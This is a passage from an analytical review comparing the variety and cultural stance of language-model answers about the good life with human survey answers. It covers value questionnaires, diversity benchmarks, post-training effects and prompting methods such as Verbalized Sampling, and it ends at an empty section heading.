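Nationality and background also leave most of the variation unexplained. Delle Fave and colleagues used people's country, age, gender, education, marital status and religion to predict whether they would mention each category. By a standard approximate measure, these factors explained only 8 to 17 percent of the variation. The researchers had expected people in more collectivist countries to talk more about relationships, but a country's individualism score didn't predict mentions of family or other relationships.

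Some of the study's categories are exclusive, because each unit of an answer got a single code. Harmony divides into four components:

| Component of harmony | Share of harmony answers |
|---|---|
| Inner peace | 37.06% |
| Balance | 29.11% |
| Contentment | 23.20% |
| Psychophysical well-being | 10.63% |

These shares add up to 100 percent and give an entropy of 1.304, so the effective number is $e^{1.304}=3.69$, out of a possible 4. People who seem to agree that happiness is harmony give answers almost as varied as four equally common ones. The shares are of units of meaning, and one person could contribute several.

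Answers about family are no more uniform. In 44 percent of them, happiness meant sharing and mutual support. Another 25 percent concerned the health and progress of family members, and 18 percent simply having a family. The remaining 13 percent fell under two further codes, whose separate shares don't appear in the paper, so the effective number of codes is between 3.6 and 3.9. A coder who labeled all of these answers "family" would record complete agreement. Broad labels could also hide differences among model answers, so a fair comparison between people and models requires equally fine labels for both.

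Three countries took part in both surveys, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much the question affects the answers. The figures are the percentages of people who mentioned family or work.

| Country | Family, asked about meaning | Family, asked about happiness | Work, asked about meaning | Work, asked about happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 43 | 20 | 43 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 55 | 31 | 29 | 13 |
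| United States | 49 | 49 | 17 | 13 |

The samples, years and codes all differ, so wording can't be the only cause. Still, sampling alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 43 to 5 percent for work in Italy. The Italian answers about happiness don't look like a fluke either, since *Conceptions of Happiness and Unhappiness among Italian Psychology Undergraduates* notes that they resemble those in earlier Italian studies. Delle Fave and colleagues warn against confusing "What is happiness?" with "What makes you happy?" Human answers about meaning are thus a poor baseline for model answers about happiness, even though both concern the good life.

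### People and models on the same tasks

Other researchers have given people and models identical tasks, but ones not closely related to the good life. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 prompts that should allow many answers. Some ask for a random choice or any one of many correct facts, and others ask for creative writing or an opinion. Eight of the authors answered every prompt. The researchers used the trained classifier that groups equivalent answers to compare these human answers with eight answers per prompt from each of three models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro).

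The people gave more distinct answers than any of the three models did when it simply answered the same prompt eight times. In the published examples, eight people asked for the best car to get in 2023 named eight different cars, while all five printed GPT-4o answers recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, the people gave seven different names, while four of the five GPT-4o answers were Maryam Mirzakhani.

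Zhang and colleagues show the human score only as a line on a chart, so they give no exact figure for the overall gap. They give figures for models alone on a larger set of 1,100 prompts, with ten answers to each. Sixteen of the 20 models averaged fewer than four distinct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average, 1.76, and Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, had the highest, 6.74.

The paper describes its human score as an approximate lower bound on human variety, because the eight people who answered all worked or studied at the same institution. That's reasonable, but the score is also biased toward more variety, because the same people wrote the paper. They had chosen the prompts for allowing varied answers, and they knew what the study was for. One of them recommended a 2025 Rivian as the best car of 2023, which counts as variety but wouldn't help a buyer much.

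The classifier is another weak point. Zhang and colleagues trained it on pairs of model answers, whereas the human answers were often only a word or two. It agreed with human judgements on 79 percent of test pairs according to the main text, but 71 percent according to an appendix. This hardly matters for the question about cars, where the gap is wide, but it might matter for answers about the meaning of life, because it is harder to tell two ideas apart than two makes of car.

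Requests for opinions are the closest of the four kinds of prompt to a good-life question, but asking which car to choose is a poor proxy for asking how to live. People have different budgets and driving habits, and no preference about cars is as widely shared as the attachment to family in the Pew survey.

Wenger and Kenett's study is stronger on the human side, with 102 people, and it covers more developers. They tested 22 models but ran their main statistical comparisons on seven, each from a different developer, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity. Everyone took three standard creativity tests:

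- **Alternative uses.** List creative uses for a common object, such as a fork or a hammer.
- **Forward flow.** Start from a given word and write down the next word that comes to mind, then the next, for up to 20 words.
- **Divergent association.** List ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

For each prompt, the researchers joined each respondent's words into a single text, embedded it and measured its cosine distance from every other respondent's text. The models' answers were much more similar to each other than the people's were. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than the people's.

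This design largely avoids the problem that all models share a writing style, since a list of words leaves little room for style. A researcher could adapt it by asking people and models to list ten things that make a life good, although a bare list would not show who decides.

The comparison includes only seven models, which make 21 pairs per prompt, while 102 people make 5,151. Using five objects and five starting words produces more data, but all of it comes from the same seven models.

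The larger difficulty is that the tests reward unusual answers, which gives people a reason to avoid obvious ones. Someone who says that their children make their life meaningful has no reason to try to be original. Neither study can therefore rule out the possibility that people's answers are far more varied than models' about uses for a fork but only slightly more varied about the good life.

*IDEAFix* (2026) measured the cosine distance between design ideas from several providers' models. Some briefs and prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas overall stayed close together and leaned heavily towards digital technology. It compared only models, so it can't show whether human designers' ideas would have varied more. The thirteen-language study does include human answers, which were less alike than those of different models, but its prompts were open-ended requests in general,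 not specifically questions about the good life.

### Which people to compare a model with

Fifty people would probably give more varied answers to "What makes a life successful?" than one model asked 50 times. The people have lived different lives, while the model's answers all come from the same trained parameters and differ mainly because of random sampling.

Comparing the model with one person asked 50 times is also flawed, because the person would remember the earlier answers and might repeat them to be consistent or change them out of boredom. A model normally starts each new conversation with no memory of the last. Zhang and colleagues note that one person would probably name the same car every time, while a population would name many. We don't usually think someone is narrow-minded for saying "my family" on 50 different days.

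One experiment comes a little closer to questioning a single person. The researchers kept each model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked it for a different one each time. All three models then gave about as many distinct answers as the eight people, though they rarely gave other answers unprompted. The comparison is still uneven, because nobody asked the people for a second answer.

Perhaps the closest human equivalent of a language model is an adviser who sees 50 strangers with the same question and forgets each one as they leave. A priest might tell all 50 to serve God, and few people would find that odd, since anyone who wanted another view could go to a different adviser. It would be more worrying if every other adviser in town gave the same answer.

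The right human group depends on what the comparison is for:

| Model answers | Human answers | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| One model, many times | Many people, once each | What changes if people consult one model instead of each other |
| Many models, once each | Many people, once each | Whether models differ from each other as much as people do |
| One model, many times | One person, many times | Whether a model is more consistent than a person |

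The first comparison fits the worry that model answers will displace human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this claim underlies the safety concerns about a hivemind, and that testing it requires knowing how varied human answers are. Wenger and Kenett made the second comparison, which treats each model as one respondent. None of the studies here attempted the third.

When each person answers only once, the spread among people reflects both lasting differences between them and some day-to-day variation in each person's answers. Researchers can separate the two for models by sampling each model repeatedly, but to do the same for people they would have to question them again. The human figure is therefore best compared with the similarity between different models, measured on one answer from each.

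How much human answers vary also depends on which people are sampled. The human answers in these studies came from eight colleagues at one institution, 102 fluent English speakers on Prolific, and national samples across 17 economies. In the Pew data, two randomly chosen Australians both mention family about 31 percent of the time. For an Australian and a Taiwanese person, the figure is about 8 percent. Mixing countries makes people look more varied, so a researcher could widen the gap between people and models that way without changing any of the models' answers.

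## Whether the shared content is individualist

Similarity scores don't identify what models' answers have in common, so they can't show whether the answers are individualist. Individualist answers also aren't necessarily similar, since they can agree that each person decides what a good life is and still recommend very different lives.

"Individualist" also has two meanings here. Psychologists mostly use it for people who put their own goals ahead of their group's, but the individualist template is about who has the authority to decide how a person lives. If a woman gives up her career to care for her parents because that is the life she most wants, she puts her family first, but on her own authority. A son who gets rich only because his father commands it pursues his own wealth on his father's authority. Most research on models' values measures goals or attitudes to religion, and very little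 measures authority.

### Survey questions answered with a number

*The American Ghost in the Machine* gave eight models the Values Survey Module, a 24-question survey by Geert Hofstede and Michael Minkov. Researchers use the average ratings to calculate six scores, including individualism, which they can compare with the scores of real countries. Each model completed the survey 50 times as "an average person" and 50 times for each of six nationalities.

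The individualism score comes from four questions about an ideal job. The models rated the importance of each feature from 1 (utmost) to 5 (very little or none), and the formula combines the mean ratings:

$$\text{Individualism}=35\,(m_{\text{security}}-m_{\text{time}})+35\,(m_{\text{respect}}-m_{\text{interest}})+C$$

The four features are job security, time for personal or home life, respect from family and friends, and interesting work. Since a rating of 1 means most important, the score rises when personal time and interesting work matter more than security and other people's respect. None of the four questions is a good-life question.

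The table shows the scores, rounded, when the models answered as an average person, an average American and an average Chinese person.

| Model | No nationality | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 104 | 104 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 66 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 88 | −1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77 | 76 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 59 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 42 | 42 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26 | 27 | −1 |
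| Mistral Large | 7 | 11 | 14 |

The scores in the first column vary too widely to look like a shared individualism. They run from 7 to 104, a total difference of about 2.8 rating points across the four questions. If the survey predicted written answers, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.1 should describe an ideal job very differently.

The paper's main result is each model's distance from real countries, calculated by adding up the differences on all six scores. Five of the eight models were closest to the United States, at distances ranging from 52 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 114 for Claude Opus 4. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large wasn't close to any of the six countries. But a model can be closest to the United States without being individualist. Claude Opus 4 scored only 26 on individualism, and the United States was its closest match because of its other scores.

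The distances also depend on the constant $C$, which centres the range of the models' own scores on 50. A different set of models or nationalities would have produced a different constant and moved every model relative to the real countries. The constant doesn't affect comparisons between the models.

For all eight models, the score without a nationality is closer to the American score than to the Chinese one, though only narrowly for GPT-4 and Mistral Large. This suggests that the models' default picture of an average person is fairly Western. But predicting how an average person rates job security is different from telling a user what makes a life successful, so the scores don't directly measure the advice a model would give.

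### Why a rating may not predict a written answer

The survey instructions were to reply with a number and no reasons. A model that would normally write "it depends on what you value", the most recognisable part of the individualist template, had to pick a rating instead.

The formula also discards most of what a written answer would show. A model that rates all four features "very important" gets the same score, the constant 6.95, as one that rates them all unimportant. Mistral Large's default score is exactly 6.95. In free text, the model would have to choose which features to mention and what to say about them, and those choices might heavily favour personal fulfilment.

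*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons for doubt. Models have probably seen the standard questionnaires in training, so they may repeat familiar answers. Many of the items are also abstract statements written for humans, and it's unclear whether a model's agreement with one predicts what it does in a concrete case.

Their alternative starts from 104 real queries, taken from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each query, and an average of 46 people rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts. The raters also filled in a questionnaire about their values. If people who cared more about tradition tended to identify with a response, for example, it became a test item for tradition. Han and colleagues then had 44 models rate the items in the same way.

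The models generally favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over tradition, power and achievement. The high ranking of self-direction, which means independent thought and action, and the low ranking of tradition fit the individualist template. The other results fit it less well, because benevolence is care for the people close to you, and the models ranked power and achievement low even though both are about getting ahead as an individual. However, these results come from models rating GPT-4o's texts rather than writing their own.

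Older questionnaire studies don't settle this question. *The high dimensional psychological profile and cultural bias of ChatGPT* (2024) concluded that ChatGPT leaned towards collectivism overall, with an emphasis on relationships and concern for others. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) used a different culture survey and found that models varied substantially. Both studies tested old models, but their disagreement suggests that the results depend on the questionnaire as well as the model.

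### Prompt language and stated nationality

If the shared content came only from English, asking in another language should change it. Luther and Brown, who also wrote the eight-model study, tested this in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025). They gave the same survey to six models, with prompts in English and Chinese. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

They combined each language with *cultural prompting*, which means telling the model to answer as people from a particular country. The table gives rounded individualism scores, and the averages are calculated from the published scores.

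| Model | English | Chinese | English, as a Chinese person | Chinese, as a Chinese person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 104 | 64 | 43 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 103 | 10 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 82 | −6 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 52 | 47 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 94 | 43 | 62 |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 43 | 34 | 47 |
| Average | 79 | 73 | 28 | 60 |

Switching to Chinese lowered the score for four models and raised it for two, so the average hardly moved. Naming the nationality in English had a much larger effect, lowering the average far more than the same instruction did in Chinese. GPT-5 scored −6 in one language and 48 in the other for what should be the same person. This may be because English-language text about China stresses collectivism more than Chinese people do when they write about themselves, but Luther and Brown didn't test this. With 20 surveys per condition, some of the smaller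 differences may be noise.

Across all six scores, both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China in every condition, although a Chinese company makes them. Luther and Brown reasonably conclude that the American lean doesn't depend only on where a developer is based. In their larger study, they attribute the lean to training data, which is plausible, but neither paper includes an analysis of training data.

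Cultural prompting also fails in some cases. In the eight-model study, it brought seven models closer to the named countries overall but moved Llama 3.1 further away. When the models answered as French people, all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France. If written answers follow the same pattern as ratings, a user who asks for a French view of success may get an American view presented as French.

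Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) report a stronger effect of language in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*. They found that GPT was more interdependent in Chinese than in English, giving more weight to group goals and less to individual ones. Baidu's ERNIE showed the same shift. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose pictures of overlapping circles to represent how close a person is to family or colleagues.

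In another test, GPT advised an insurance company on which of two slogans to use. It leaned towards "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese and "Your future, your peace of mind" in English. This is closer to advice than a rating is, but advertising is supposed to suit its audience, so a consultant could recommend the family slogan for Chinese customers without holding any view about what matters in life.

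Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, argue that the shift is specific to particular models and tasks. They tested eight models on 30 to 60 items per experiment, whereas Lu and colleagues used 4 to 12 per task. Prompt language had no overall effect in any of the four main experiments, although it affected GPT's answers in two and ERNIE's in one.

The replication isn't exact, because Lu and colleagues hadn't released their items. One of the four experiments also told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could easily hide an effect of language. Still, a large and general shift should have appeared in more of the eight models. Language probably moves a model's ratings sometimes, but not reliably and not always in the expected direction.

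A developer's country doesn't reliably predict how individualist its model is, either. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared American and Chinese models on tasks from cultural psychology and often found the reverse of the human pattern. In one image task, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 showed more of a context-focused style than Baidu's image model did, though psychologists associate that style with East Asia.

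None of these studies asked a question about the good life. A researcher would have to collect Chinese answers about success to learn whether they give more weight to family, and would need Chinese human answers to judge whether that weight was right.

### What low scores for faith mean

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* is more relevant. Its 1,229 questions include free-text ones such as "How can life have meaning even when I am suffering?", and language models graded 28 models' answers on seven dimensions of a good life. Gloo, the company that directed the research, built on six dimensions from a Harvard programme and added faith as a seventh.

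The proprietary models' *tangential* scores look like a shared secular outlook. These scores measure how an answer to a question about something else, such as money, deals with faith or character. They ranged from 18 to 27 percent on faith and from 76 to 91 percent on character, whichever company made the model. Each dimension also has a *subjective* score for free-text answers to its own questions and an *objective* score for multiple-choice questions. But the combined score, which is the geometric mean of all three, ranged from 30 to 43 percent on faith and from 34 to 87 percent on character for the same models.

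The table shows the components of the faith score for one model from each of six developers, plus a very small Llama model. The last column gives the subjective score for character.

| Model | Faith, objective | Faith, subjective | Faith, tangential | Character, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74% | 43% | 25% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 39% | 23% | 90% |
| Grok 3 | 61% | 42% | 23% | 90% |
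| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 40% | 27% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 38% | 22% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 39% | 23% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28% | 35% | 17% | 85% |

The objective scores reflect knowledge of world religions. Identifying the most important prayer in Judaism, for example, earns a model points but doesn't show whether it would advise anyone to pray. In the objective test for character, models choose which of two acts is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. The proprietary models' scores on this test ranged from 6 to 80 percent, which explains most of the spread in their combined character scores.

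The free-text scores are much more alike, but this isn't strong evidence that the answers are alike. Llama 3.2 1B is far less accurate about religion than o3, yet its subjective scores are within 8 points of o3's on faith and 6 on character. Such similar scores for such different models may reflect the grading rubric as much as the answers.

The rubric also helps to explain why faith scores are low. A judge model first decides whether an answer is relevant to faith. For the tangential score, irrelevant answers drop out of the average, so a model loses nothing by never mentioning religion. It loses points when it mentions religion briefly. The judge then answers 25 yes-or-no questions with different weights, and the raw total is multiplied by 100/32.5. Questions about whether the answer refers to the principles of faith, agrees with most of them and urges the user to act on them are worth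 13 points. The other positive weights add up to 17.25, so an answer that earned all of those but none of the 13 would score

$$17.25\times\frac{100}{32.5}\approx 53$$

Suppose someone asks how to cope with losing a job, and the model suggests exercise, friends, prayer and a budget. The judge might count the answer as relevant to faith because of the single word "prayer" and then give it few of the 13 points. If many answers to the roughly 300 free-text questions outside the faith dimension were lists like this, the model would get low tangential scores for faith even if it had no particular attitude to religion.

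Low faith scores therefore show that the answers contain little religious content by this rubric, but not that they are individualist. Advice can be secular without being individualist, as in "Serve your neighbours before yourself", and advice on a religious topic can still rest on the user's own authority, as in "Find the spiritual path that feels right to you". The high character scores don't point to individualism either, because the benchmark defines character as acting for the good in all circumstances and giving up some happiness now for greater happiness later.

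The rubric gives an answer one point for encouraging introspection and another for acknowledging diverse values, both of which are part of the individualist template. But it also gives a point for "exhorting" the reader in line with clear values, which an answer that leaves everything to the user would probably miss.

The benchmark's answers may be more useful than its scores, because a researcher with access to them could code who has the authority in each answer. About 60 of the free-text questions concern meaning and about 28 concern happiness, though not all of them are about the good life (one asks how to feel more attractive). Models from several developers answered them all.

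### Model answers and the range of human preferences

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares the values in models' free-text answers with the values people prefer. The comparison uses a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The paper also introduces Community Alignment, a separate dataset of people's choices between model responses.

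The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, so its results are not about good-life questions. For each prompt the researchers prepared three responses, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced between them. People chose among these and a default response from a Llama model. The main analysis covers two dimensions from the World Values Survey:

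- **Traditional versus secular-rational** contrasts religious and traditional beliefs with an emphasis on reason and social change.
- **Survival versus self-expression** contrasts economic and physical security with individual autonomy.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. A judge based on GPT-4o decided which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. The judge was right on 80 to 91 percent of the researchers' own labelled responses.

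People's preferences centred on the balanced responses but spread widely in every country. In English, all 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side. Fifty-nine percent of people preferred answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security (survival values), than any model's answers were on average. Only 15 percent of sets of four answers from one model included a traditional answer, and 30 percent included one that favoured survival values.

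This is the best evidence here that models lean towards similar values as well as write in a similar style, because the models wrote freely and the comparison included a human population. The lean varied somewhat by language. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The method could exaggerate how extreme the models are. An answer slightly more secular than the balanced one seems to count the same as a militantly secular one, so a model that leaned slightly in the same direction every time would get the most extreme score possible. People also chose from ready-made responses, and someone who prefers a traditional answer when it's offered might not write one, so the gap might have been smaller if people had answered the prompts themselves.

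Self-expression is also not quite the template's individualism. It includes personal autonomy, but preferring autonomy to security is different from saying that each person defines a good life for themselves. The researchers wrote some response sets on a separate dimension for individual versus collective values, but the main results don't include that dimension.

### Neutral or individualist

None of these studies collected answers about success or meaning from several developers' models and coded them for autonomy, duty, family or religion. The closest study that coded free text, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, scored three models' advice on personal dilemmas. So the claim that models' answers about the good life share an individualist stance rests on indirect evidence and single examples.

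The template is hard to interpret, however accurately it is counted, because "It depends on the person" may either express a view about the good life or avoid expressing one.

The case for reading "you decide" as neutral starts from how little a model knows about the person asking. Someone who types "What makes a life successful?" could be a monk, a banker or a teenager. The human surveys confirm that people disagree about the answer, and a company has good reason not to press one view on millions of users. A librarian who asks what you like to read isn't claiming that all books are equally good. On this reading, "you decide" is close to a truism, because even a person who lives by God's law has to decide to follow it.

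Defenders of the other reading can accept all of that and still object to the way many answers end. "Only you can define success" implies that parents, a community or God cannot. Many people who live by those authorities would say that a person can be wrong about whether their own life went well. A neutral answer would leave open whether the individual has the final say, and could mention that people disagree about it.

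The objection seems right about that sentence, but not about every sentence that contains "depends". The invented examples below all sound like the template, and a hurried coder might give them all the same label.

| Sentence | What it claims | Could someone who puts duty first agree? |
|---|---|---|
| "People answer this question very differently." | People disagree | Yes |
| "I'd need to know more about your situation." | The model lacks information | Yes |
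| "It depends on the person, since a parent owes things that a monk doesn't." | Duties vary with a person's role | Yes, and it supports their view |
| "Nobody else can live your life for you." | Each person has to act for themselves | Probably |
| "Only you can decide what counts as success." | The individual is the authority | No |

Only the last sentence clearly makes the individual the authority. In the template checklist, it would count as "self as authority", while the first and third would count only as "dependence clauses". A high rate of dependence clauses would be compatible with neutrality, but neutrality would hardly explain a high rate of "self as authority" sentences.

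The last column is guesswork, and Han and colleagues' work shows that such guesses are risky. They compared the value labels in two existing datasets with the values of people who identified with the texts. Only 5 percent of the items sampled from one dataset and 10 percent from the other matched their original labels. Labels for individualism could be similarly inaccurate.

Researchers could also use their method to remedy this, by showing sentences like these to people whose values they had measured and asking how close each sentence is to the person's own thinking. If traditional people reject "only you can decide what counts as success" and independent-minded people welcome it, the sentence expresses a view. If traditional people accept it as readily as everyone else, it works as a neutral remark, whatever its wording implies.

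The results from Zhang, Milli and colleagues are some evidence against the idea that models simply avoid taking sides. The models' answers leaned to one side, whereas neutral answers should have resembled the balanced responses, which the researchers wrote to avoid taking sides and which matched the middle of people's preferences. But the prompts asked for help with ordinary tasks, where models may not try to be neutral, and a question about the meaning of life could make them more cautious.

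A more direct test would vary what the user has already said. One user writes, "I believe a good life means doing my duty to my parents. How can I live well?" Another writes, "I believe a good life means following my own path. How can I live well?" A neutral model would help both users live by their stated beliefs, or question both beliefs equally. An individualist model would remind the first user that the choice is ultimately theirs, without reminding the second that they may have obligations they didn't choose. The coder would compare how often such reminders appear in the two sets of answers, and wouldn't have to decide whether any single reminder was neutral.

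Questions about someone else's life would test the same thing without inviting advice. Suppose a user asks, "My grandfather gave up his own plans to care for his parents, and he always regretted it. Was his life a success?" The model can't reply that the grandfather should decide, because he has already judged his choice. It could say that he failed by his own standards, that he succeeded because he did his duty, or that people would disagree about his life. If models from every developer treated his regret as decisive, they would share the individualist view that each person has the final authority to judge their own life.

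## Experiments that make answers more or less alike

Even if models from every developer judged a life by the person's own regrets, researchers would still not know why the models agreed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models resemble each other because developers share training data, train on other models' text or use similar post-training, but do not test these explanations. Researchers can learn more by changing one part of how a model is trained or used and comparing its answers before and after. They have done this with training, sampling and prompts, though mostly for stories, poems and metaphors.

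### Base models and post-trained models

A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Then, in preference training, it learns from ratings or comparisons to favour the answers people like. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human feedback made answers less varied than supervised fine-tuning did.

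In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras measured how much diversity models lost at each stage of post-training. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy from every stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

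The table shows the mean cosine similarity among 16 answers to the same prompt, calculated from the distances in the paper. The prompts on contested topics come from the PRISM dataset. The embedding model differs from the one in the hivemind study, so the figures can't be compared with that study's threshold of 0.8.

| Last completed stage | Contested topics, Think | Contested topics, Instruct | Stories, Think | Stories, Instruct |
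|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DPO | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Most of the increase came in the first stage, when the models learned to imitate examples. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had written the examples for Think. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. This gives some support to the idea that training on other models' text makes answers more alike. But Karouzos and colleagues didn't vary the number of sources while keeping everything else fixed, and the two versions ended up almost equally repetitive.

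A third version, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages and kept about 93 percent of the base model's variety on average, but a model judge rated its stories no better than the base model's. On contested topics, the same judge preferred the fully trained models' answers to the base model's more than 80 percent of the time.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Narrowing among correct answers made up less than a tenth of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83 percent on instructions with checkable requirements. Nobody can divide the loss this way for questions about the good life, because they have no answer key to separate mistakes from unusual views.

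The models' wording became more varied even as their meaning narrowed. In Think's stories, a length-adjusted measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. When a classifier compared answers on contested topics, Think's still contradicted each other more than they agreed, but Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different views or just inconsistency. Two models with a similarity of 0.91 could therefore differ in how much their stances vary.

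### Training a model towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) directly tested whether post-training can make a model's stance uniform. They used everyday dilemmas covering six cultural dimensions, such as collectivism versus individualism. Each dilemma had two possible actions, one for each end of a dimension. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end.

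With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even when they had initially leaned the other way. The effect extended to questions about work and family, which the training had left out, and to free-text answers, although the training used only multiple-choice questions.

One-sided examples in post-training could therefore produce an individualist or a collectivist stance, depending on which side they favor, so an individualist stance doesn't have to come from the text a base model learned from. The experiment doesn't show that this happened in any commercial model, and Dierking and colleagues point out that real post-training combines many aims.

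At first the models could also answer from either perspective when instructed, but with more training they increasingly chose the trained side regardless. In most failures they no longer recognised which answer fitted the requested view, and only a small share were refusals. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the ability to answer from either side and mostly preserved the default stance.

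Experiments on good-life questions need to test a model's default answers separately from what it can write on request. A model that always tells users to define success for themselves might still write well about a life of duty when asked, or it might have lost the ability.

### How a taste for the familiar could narrow answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who rate answers contribute to the narrowing without meaning to. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the score for an answer $y$ to a given prompt has two main parts:

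$$\text{score}(y)=u(y)+\alpha\ln b(y)+\text{noise}$$

Here $u(y)$ is how good the answer really is. The base model's probability for the answer, $b(y)$, stands in for how typical it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Preference training raises the expected score but penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a weight $\beta$ on the penalty. The best solution gives each answer a probability $p(y)$ such that

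$$p(y)\propto b(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{u(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\alpha/\beta$$

When several answers are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. That leaves the base model's probability raised to a power above 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

Suppose a base model gives four equally good answers to "Name one meaning of life" and always words each answer the same way. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, then $\gamma=3$, and the answers' shares, which are invented for this example, change as follows.

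| Answer | Base model | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Making your own purpose | 40% | 64% |
| Love | 30% | 27% |
| Serving God | 20% | 8% |
| Raising a family | 10% | 1% |

The effective number of ideas falls from 3.60 to 2.43, although no rater thought that making your own purpose was a better answer than serving God.

The formula applies to whole texts, so ideas with a stock phrasing gain the most. Suppose two ideas each have a 40 percent share in the base model, but one is always expressed in the same sentence and the other is spread evenly over four sentences. With $\gamma=3$, the first becomes 16 times as common as the second ($0.4^3$ against $4\times0.1^3$). If "only you can decide" is such a stock sentence, it could crowd out views that people express in many ways.

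To test whether raters have this preference, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score, but raters tended to judge the more typical one more helpful. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but the preference may not all be bias. Typical text could also be clearer, and a correctness score wouldn't capture that.

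The argument could also explain why different developers' models give similar answers. If their base models learned from much the same text, their most typical answers would be similar, and each company's raters could independently push its model towards those answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues don't test this.

A preference for familiar text can't easily explain the diversity lost before preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the Tulu 3 family of models on poems and found that embedding diversity fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after preference training with DPO. As with Olmo 3, the larger drop came during supervised fine-tuning, when the model was imitating examples. Ratings may still have influenced which examples the developers chose.

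### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Verbalized Sampling, the remedy proposed by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of one joke. The idea is that a model asked for one answer gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a distribution gives something closer to the range in its training text. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept naming states like California and Texas. When asked for probabilities instead, Claude 4 Sonnet gave the 50 states values close to their frequencies in a large collection of web text.

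In creative writing, the method raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level for ordinary prompts. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The middle column below is for a prompt that asks for several outputs but not their probabilities.

| Task | One at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
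| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also finds little benefit from adding probabilities. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request for all answers reached 92.8 percent coverage, and adding probabilities lowered it to 87.2 percent. With a different prompt format, adding probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 76.3 to 77.6 percent.

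Zhang, Yu and colleagues checked quality using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The basic version of the method reduced quality somewhat, but less in larger models.

The method could probably produce a wider range of answers about the good life, but it is designed to match the training text rather than the views of a population. If that text contains more self-help than sermons, the answers and their probabilities might reflect the same imbalance.

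### Changing the sampling method

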